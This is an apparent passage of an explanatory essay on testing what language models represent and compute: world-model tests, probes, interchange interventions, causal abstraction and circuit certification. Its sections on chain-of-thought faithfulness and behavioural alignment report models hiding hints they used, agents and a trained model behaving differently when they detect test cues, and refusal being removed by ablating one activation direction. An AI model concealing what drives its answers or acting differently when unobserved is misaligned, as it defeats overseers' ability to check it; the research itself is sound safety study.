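According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), such tables have rank at most d exactly when a simple machine can reproduce the language model. The machine stores d numbers and updates them after each token by a linear rule that depends on the token and its position. Real models satisfy the condition only approximately. Even a model that satisfied it exactly might not work like this machine inside, just as the counting box doesn't work like the parity box.

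### Does the model keep track of the world?

A model trained on descriptions of journeys might learn to predict the next turn by tracking the traveler's position on a map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test such claims using only the model's outputs.

A model can pass the most obvious test, whether its next step is legal, without tracking anything. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

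Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations, using Myhill–Nerode equivalence. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should allow a continuation that is legal from only one of those states only after the sequence that leads there. In the disc game, the program that ignores the board would fail the second test, since it allows every continuation after every sequence.

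Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted each model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

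The models were also less accurate when routes required detours. Vafa told MIT News in 2024 that closing 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Some models trained on Othello games, and existing language models given logic puzzles, also performed well on some tasks without a coherent model of the game or puzzle.

The tests treat any continuation below a chosen probability as forbidden. A model trained on the shortest routes may give a low probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so the tests may partly measure the habits of drivers in the training data. This objection doesn't apply to the models Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks through the city, and the maps reconstructed from those models were still wrong.

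A model could also represent its position correctly but use that information badly. Probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, did seem to find the current location. The output tests refute the claim that the whole model behaves as if it had an accurate map, but not the claim that some part of it represents position.

### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested models by training them further. A network that had learned a particular set of states should use them when it learns a new task from a few examples. The reasoning is similar to Gareth Evans's argument that learning could distinguish a speaker who knows the parts of sentences from one who knows only a list of sentences.

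In the simplest version, the experimenter randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each state of the world, trains the network on a small sample and examines its predictions for other inputs. After many repetitions with new assignments, inputs from the same state should have received the same predictions, and inputs from different states should often have received different ones. For Othello, the networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves, even when the pieces were in different positions.

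In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated planets moving around a sun. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't encountered. They then trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's force predictions fitted a nonsensical formula instead, and the formula differed between sets of solar systems.

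This is good evidence that accurate predictions of orbits needn't come from Newton's laws, but it is less clear that the network should have learned those laws. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse, which Kepler's geometric rules describe as accurately as Newton's laws do. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit, so the original training gave the network little information about part of what it later had to predict. A simulation in which planets noticeably disturbed one another would have been a fairer test, because Kepler's rules would fail.

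### When a model writes down its steps

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before giving an answer. These steps are also outputs, not a direct view of the intermediate structure, and a model can produce a plausible explanation that leaves out what determined its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

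They also trained models in settings where following an incorrect hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These hints were easy to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests in 2025 with hints of varying difficulty. When a hint was so complicated that a model needed written steps to use it, those steps nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. A chain of thought is therefore much better evidence about calculations that a model can't do without it. If a chain of thought doesn't mention a simpler influence, that is little evidence that the influence was absent.

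### Models that pass every test

Developers also use outputs to judge whether a model will behave safely. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite set of tests can separate two hypotheses about a model if both predict the same behaviour in every test.

The argument allows a model's behaviour to depend on signals that it is being tested, such as the wording of its instructions. Let h be the history of an interaction so far, z the signal and a the model's next action. Suppose two hypotheses, θ and θ′, give

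π_θ(a | h, z) = π_θ′(a | h, z)

for every history in the tests and every signal that can occur there, where π is the probability of the action. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same probability for every possible test record, so no analysis of the records can favour θ over θ′. They may still predict different behaviour elsewhere.

The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion resembles Moore's result about machines that behave differently only after an experiment ends. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that two of the possible hypotheses agree on every tested history but disagree on others. It would not apply if an investigator could rule out one of the two on other grounds, as Moore's experimenter did by knowing a limit on the number of states.

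Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without touching lava. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while the other took shortcuts if it detected few guardrails. In the tests, guardrails always marked the safe route, and the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively, over 100,000 runs each. When guardrails were present only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

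He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" after one set of instructions and "comply" after another. It did this perfectly on new questions when the instructions kept their original wording. When he paraphrased them, it gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time, mostly because it gave neither label. The experiment shows that someone can build a model of this kind, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one. The model had also learned to respond to particular wording and showed little sign of a general ability to recognise tests.

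The less information a model receives about whether it is being tested, the less its average behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If the two are equally likely beforehand, and the signal the model receives carries I nats of information about which is happening (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the limit is ten percentage points.

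If tests don't differ from real use, ordinary statistics applies. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But suppose a cue appears in one real conversation in 1,000 and never in the tests. The cue carries so little information that √(2I) is below three percentage points, yet a model could fail every time the cue appears and still pass any number of tests.

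## Do recordings and interventions settle what a neural network represents?

Someone who has a network's file can run the network on any input, including one with a cue that rarely turns up in conversation. They can record every activation, change one of them and let the rest of the calculation continue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these recordings are exact and the experiments perfectly repeatable.

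However, an activation is only a number. Suppose one unit reaches 3.7 whenever a text mentions Dallas. The recording shows that value, but the unit could represent Texas, large cities or nothing in particular. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the meaningful variables in a network "unseen entities that we must posit" and compare them to subatomic particles. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, a representation of Texas is a hypothetical construct, even though the activation can be observed directly.

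In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for claiming that a network's activations represent something, such as Texas. The activations must carry information about Texas, the network must use this information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent, for example by indicating Texas when the text is about somewhere else. Researchers test the first condition by reading the activations and the second by changing them.

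### What a probe can read

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a probe might multiply each activation in a layer by a weight, add up the results and classify a noun as plural if the total is positive. If the probe classifies nouns correctly in new sentences, the layer carries information about whether a noun is singular or plural. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations. Researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

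A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. A layer's activations usually identify the current word, so a large probe could memorise that "dogs" is plural and "dog" is singular. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can only memorise these labels. If a large probe scores 97% on plurals and 92% on the random labels, while a small one scores 95% and 60%, the small probe's result is better evidence about the network, although its score on plurals is lower.

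Another check is to run the probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

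*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did something similar with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns of activation correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this to some extent. The usual correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is not very surprising, because even a random network tends to give different activations for different words, and a word like "awful" is a good clue to the reviewer's opinion. The paper therefore recommends comparing every result with that of a randomised network. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

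A network may not use even the information that training put there. A probe of the counting box could tell state 0 from state 2 perfectly, although this difference never affects the display. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained language networks on tasks where certain grammatical properties did not help, and found that probes could still read those properties from the activations. In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a network's predictions changed when they removed the information that a probe relied on. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

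### Setting the middle value to 10

An intervention can remove information or set an activation to a chosen value. For an input of 3, both boxes return 8, although box one doubles before adding and box two adds before doubling. If an engineer sets the middle value to 10, box one adds 2 and returns 12, while box two doubles it and returns 20.

This seems to settle which box is which, but the engineer has assumed that both boxes store the middle value on the same scale as the input. Nobody knows the scale in advance in a neural network. Suppose someone claims that box one really adds 1 first, and that it stores the result u in a disguised form, m, where

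u = m/2 + 1.

To set u to 10, the engineer has to set m to 18, and box one then returns 18 + 2 = 20, as the claim predicts. The same holds for every value, because m + 2 always equals 2(m/2 + 1). The intervention refutes the claim only if the engineer can rule out defining u as m/2 + 1.

Some interventions reveal differences in wiring. Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models*, compare a model that calculates x(y + z) with one that calculates xy + xz. The two models agree on every input. With x = 2 and y = z = 1, for example, both return 4. But if an experimenter changes x to 3 on just one of the wires that lead to a multiplication, the first model, which multiplies only once, returns 3 × 2 = 6, while the second returns 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. This test requires a wire that the experimenter can reach. Orujlu and colleagues warn that many different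 sets of internal channels can describe the same mechanism, so a channel needs some physical anchor before changing it has a definite meaning.

### Swapping activations between runs

An experimenter who doesn't know the scale of a variable can copy its value from another run. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs a network on a base input and a donor input, replaces some of the base run's activations with those from the donor run, and lets the base run finish. The experimenter can then make the same swap in a proposed algorithm to get its prediction of the network's output.

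In one example task, the network sees four items, split into a left pair and a right pair, and must answer "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

| Run | Items | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A B, C C | no | yes | false |
| Donor | D D, E F | yes | no | false |
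| Base with the donor's left value | – | yes | yes | true |

The answer is "false" for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. If swapping the activations thought to store the left result also makes the network answer "true", this is evidence that those activations do store it. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

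Swaps cannot distinguish the two arithmetic boxes. Each box's output depends only on its middle value, so replacing that value with the one from a donor run reproduces the donor's output. If the donor input is 9, both boxes return 20. For a swap to be informative, the swapped variable must combine with something else in the base run.

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind these experiments. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that interventions on the two have matching effects. In the simplest version, each variable has its own group of units. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search for variables spread across many units. The method looks for an invertible map φ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The experimenter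 swaps these coordinates and converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ to make the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

The map φ resembles the function f in Anderson's argument about mental images. That function let a propositional theory imitate any process on pictures, and much of the debate about causal abstraction is over whether φ can similarly let a network be matched to any algorithm.

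### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty by testing a simple claim with a clear prediction. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". It may do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may just have memorised a link between the two cities. It never writes "Texas", so we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

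The researchers trained a separate network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using features, most of which are inactive at a time. They worked out what each feature stood for from the texts that activated it, and found some that responded to Texas. They also found features for California, using a similar sentence about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on the California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". When they used features for Georgia instead, the answer was "Atlanta".

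This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the sentence still mentioned Dallas and a memorised link between the cities should still have produced "Austin". The experiment also meets Harding's three conditions reasonably well, including the one about misrepresentation, since the altered activations indicated California in a sentence about a city in Texas.

However, the analysis found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model uses a representation of Texas, but not that it uses only that representation. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so successes like this one aren't representative.

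Experiments on Othello give similar evidence about a larger structure. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves and used probes to find activations indicating what was on each square. When they changed the activations to indicate a different board, the network predicted legal moves for the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network couldn't have memorised moves for them.

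### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

None of these experiments shows that its explanation is the only one that would have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that calculated "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

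One way to explain such a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. A unit can have more than one interpretation. For example, if a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2, and it can be read as "or" if the the threshold is between 0 and 1, or as "and" if the threshold is between 1 and 2. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

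The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that store its variables. A search using only two algorithms found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

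These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs (ignoring the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added), so an explanation has few cases to account for. When they trained networks to calculate several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A circuit that can produce the behaviour alone also needn't be the one that produces it in the intact network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it overdetermination when several paths are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If a researcher removes one path and the output stays the same, another path may have compensated. Two sufficient circuits are therefore not always rival explanations, since the network may contain both. But a single unit can't be both the "or" and the "and" of one algorithm, and no test in the study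 could determine which it was.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

The problem is more serious if φ can be as complicated as the experimenter likes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few conditions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, at least for the kind of swaps that researchers use in practice. The conditions are that:

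- there are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers, as is the case for text
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the map φ can put the algorithm's variable in some of its coordinates and enough information to identify the input in the others. After a swap, these coordinates together determine the algorithm's answer, so φ⁻¹ can compute that answer and supply activations that make the network output it. The match is perfect even though the map, rather than the network, has carried out the algorithm.

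Sutter and colleagues then checked whether a training procedure could find such maps. They used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order in which the two names appeared. With a complicated φ, the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for models with random weights, which could not do the task. The experiment therefore went beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

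The training procedure didn't always succeed. On the task with two pairs of items, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and calculates the answer from the copy and the other three items. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. They suspect their maps were too small, since the network's activations seemed to identify the first item. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

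### Can researchers narrow the choice?

An obvious remedy is to restrict φ to simple maps, so that the tests can fail. A linear map, for example, can rotate a layer's activations but can't build a lookup table from them. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, a complicated map matched the algorithm at every stage of training, while a linear map came close to matching it only once the model had learned the task.

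The restriction needs justification, just as Anderson's critics needed a reason to limit a theory's basic processes. Researchers have found that networks store some information nonlinearly, and there is no general reason why all of it should be stored linearly. Whether an encoding looks linear can also depend on how one describes the variable. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly at reading whether an Othello square held a black or a white piece. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes did very well at reading whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. A probe's failure to read one variable is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a closely related one.

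Randomised networks are a useful control here too. If φ works as well on a random network as on a trained one, its success is not evidence of what training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These can show whether a result depends on a particular block or on the later part of training, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that both work only on the trained network.

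Researchers can also compare explanations by testing them on interventions that weren't used to find them. A map that Sutter and colleagues fitted to one kind of swap need not predict what happens when someone adds noise to the same activations, removes them or uses them in a different sentence. If the activations represent Texas, putting them into a sentence about the governor of a state should also change the network's answer. This follows Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test widely separated parts of a network of laws, and it is probably the best practical defence against maps that are too flexible. Such tests still can't distinguish two explanations that differ only in scale, such as the two accounts of box one.

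Some researchers doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes this view and treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a stated range of questions about interventions.

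This standard is sensible for someone who wants to stop a model from giving a certain kind of answer. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the model has a hidden aim, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about whether it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more than prediction, and call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. But comparing an algorithm's steps with activations requires a map between them, so this standard also depends on which maps are acceptable.

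### Two networks that differ only inside

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Same behavior, different mechanism* how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about the inside of a network. They started with two small networks that behave the same way.

The recurrent network has four units, each of which receives signals from the other three. A unit should switch on only when an odd number of those three were on at the previous step, and the four units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is unit 1's state two steps later.

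To see what this network does, write −1 for a unit that is on and +1 for one that is off. The rule then amounts to multiplying the three incoming values. If the units start at s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ and make no mistakes, units 2, 3 and 4 take the values s₁s₃s₄, s₁s₂s₄ and s₁s₂s₃ after one step. Unit 1 then multiplies these together:

s₁³s₂²s₃²s₄² = s₁.

The squares all equal 1, so the output is just the input. Each possible mistake reverses the sign. A unit that is right with probability p multiplies the average result by 2p − 1, and four units have a chance to make a mistake, so the average agreement between input and output is

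0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155.

The output therefore matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578.

The other network is a chain. Unit 1 receives no signals, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. After two steps, unit 3 matches the input if both copies were right or both were wrong. The probability of this is 0.697² + 0.303², again about 0.578. Experiments that only set the input and read the output after two steps therefore can't tell the two networks apart, however many times they are repeated.

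The equivalence depends on the delay. When He and colleagues compared the networks, the output probabilities differed by up to 0.477 after one step and 0.074 after three. But they proved that, for any recurrent network of this kind and any chosen delay, some network without loops behaves the same way at that delay. One builds it by making a separate copy of all the units for each step.

Recording a single interior unit is enough to distinguish the recurrent network from the chain. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and the others start off. In the recurrent network, unit 2 receives two active signals, an even number, so it comes on 20% of the time. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1 and comes on 69.7% of the time. With a sensor that makes mistakes on 10% of trials, recording one interior unit over a range of starting states produced odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units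 produced the same odds after about four trials.

### The cost of a claim about the inside

He and colleagues generalised this into a minimum cost for any claim about a mechanism. A trial gives evidence against a rival mechanism to the extent that the two predict different results. One can measure this by the average gain in log odds per trial, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. The difficult rival is the one that makes the claim false but gives results most like those of the true mechanism. If an experimenter devotes a fraction wₐ of the trials to experiment a, the best achievable evidence per trial against the most difficult rival is

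D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σₐ wₐ KLₐ ].

Suppose a procedure wrongly asserts a false claim with probability at most α, and is certain to assert the claim eventually if it is true. On average, it then needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, this is 3.0/0.1, or 30 trials. The 37 outputs that an observer needed to tell unit A from unit B earlier are an example of the same formula, with a single rival and a D* of about 0.081.

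More trials don't help if D* is zero, as it is for the recurrent network and the chain when one can see only their outputs after two steps. The procedure then leads one to assert the claim at most 5% of the time, even when the claim is true.

The formula gives a lower bound on the number of trials, and real experiments need more. He and colleagues proved that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach the bound, but only as α becomes extremely small. In a simulation with α close to 0.05, such an experimenter needed 4.65 times as many trials as the bound on average. At that rate, the experiment would take about 140 trials instead of 30.

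Access to part of a network may not be enough either. In one network of five units, two of which the experimenter can't record, the recordings depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliability scores (the 2p − 1 above), just as the measurements in the equations determined bc but not b or c. Recording the other three units for longer doesn't separate the scores, but setting one of the hidden units once does.

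### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and his colleagues then applied the method to trained networks. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, with six hidden units each, to determine whether a sequence contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To measure a network's circuit, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units whose activations, when copied from a donor run, gave the donor's result more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

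Language models also differed in which attention heads could transfer an answer. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text, and GPT-2 Small has 144 of them. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, transferring the answer from a donor sentence took three heads. In five models with the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting points, two heads were enough, and the pair was different in each model. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

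The number of interventions needed to establish such a claim depends on how far the best set of heads is above the threshold. In GPT-2 Small, the best three heads succeed 90.5% of the time, only half a percentage point above the 90% threshold, and certifying them took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In one of the other models, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and 391 interventions were enough. The margin is 15 times larger and the number of interventions about 240 times smaller, which roughly fits a rule that the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin.

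Most studies use far fewer interventions and report the success rate they observe. He and colleagues simulated this with 100 sentences for each set of heads. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, the simulated researcher wrongly claimed to have found a set above it 38% of the time. Testing many sets and reporting the best makes this error more likely, as it did in the salmon study.

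Finally, He and colleagues audited seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim in advance, along with a prediction of how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and for 89% of these the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. When naming capital cities, three models from one family were all at least 99.9% accurate, but one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

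They also tested whether refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, meaning a fixed pattern that can be present more or less strongly. Five of the models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. With one direction removed, none of them refused more than 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The objection about φ applies less to these audits, because He and colleagues swapped the outputs of whole heads and found the directions by subtracting average activations, without training a complicated map.

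A certified claim is still narrow. For GPT-2 Small, the claim is that copying three particular heads' outputs at the last word is enough to change the answer in more than 90% of sentences of a certain form. It doesn't cover what the heads calculate, which other parts supply them with information, or what happens in other kinds of sentence. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads for the same task in the same model. The three certified heads belong to a small group in that circuit that passes on which name is repeated, so that later heads avoid it. Both descriptions can be correct, since three heads may be enough to change the answer while many more help to produce it.

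The refusal results leave similar questions open. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if its opening words included a typical refusal phrase, so the results don't show how good the other replies were. They also don't show whether the direction represents harmfulness, disapproval or just a tendency to begin with an apology. To find out, someone would have to test cases where these differ, such as a harmless request that a model has instructions to decline.

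### The unfolding argument

The recurrent network and the chain also bear on a dispute about consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form an integrated whole, which it measures with φ (unrelated to the map φ above). Roughly, φ is how much power over its own past and future states the system would lose if it were cut in the least damaging way. φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network but zero for the chain, where unit 1 receives no signals and cutting off its input therefore changes nothing.

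In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used networks of this kind to argue against integrated information theory. Any network with loops can be "unfolded" into one without loops that has the same inputs and outputs. Scientists ultimately judge whether people are conscious by what they say or do, and the unfolded network would produce the same words and actions as the original. Yet the theory must count the network with loops as conscious and the unfolded one as not. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this type are either false or scientifically untestable.

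He and colleagues reply that the argument shows only that behaviour can't distinguish the two structures. An internal recording can distinguish them, and takes about 17 trials in their example. Every equivalence they constructed held only for a particular delay or set of recordings, and failed under a different measurement. They consider it an ordinary empirical question whether a system has the structure the theory requires.

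This answers the objection that nobody could find out which structure a system has. But Doerig and colleagues could accept this answer, because their argument is about the link between structure and experience. Recordings can show that φ is 0.28 bits in one network and zero in the other, but to show that a system with a higher φ has more experience, scientists would need an independent sign of experience. The signs they normally use are reports and behaviour, which are the same in both networks.
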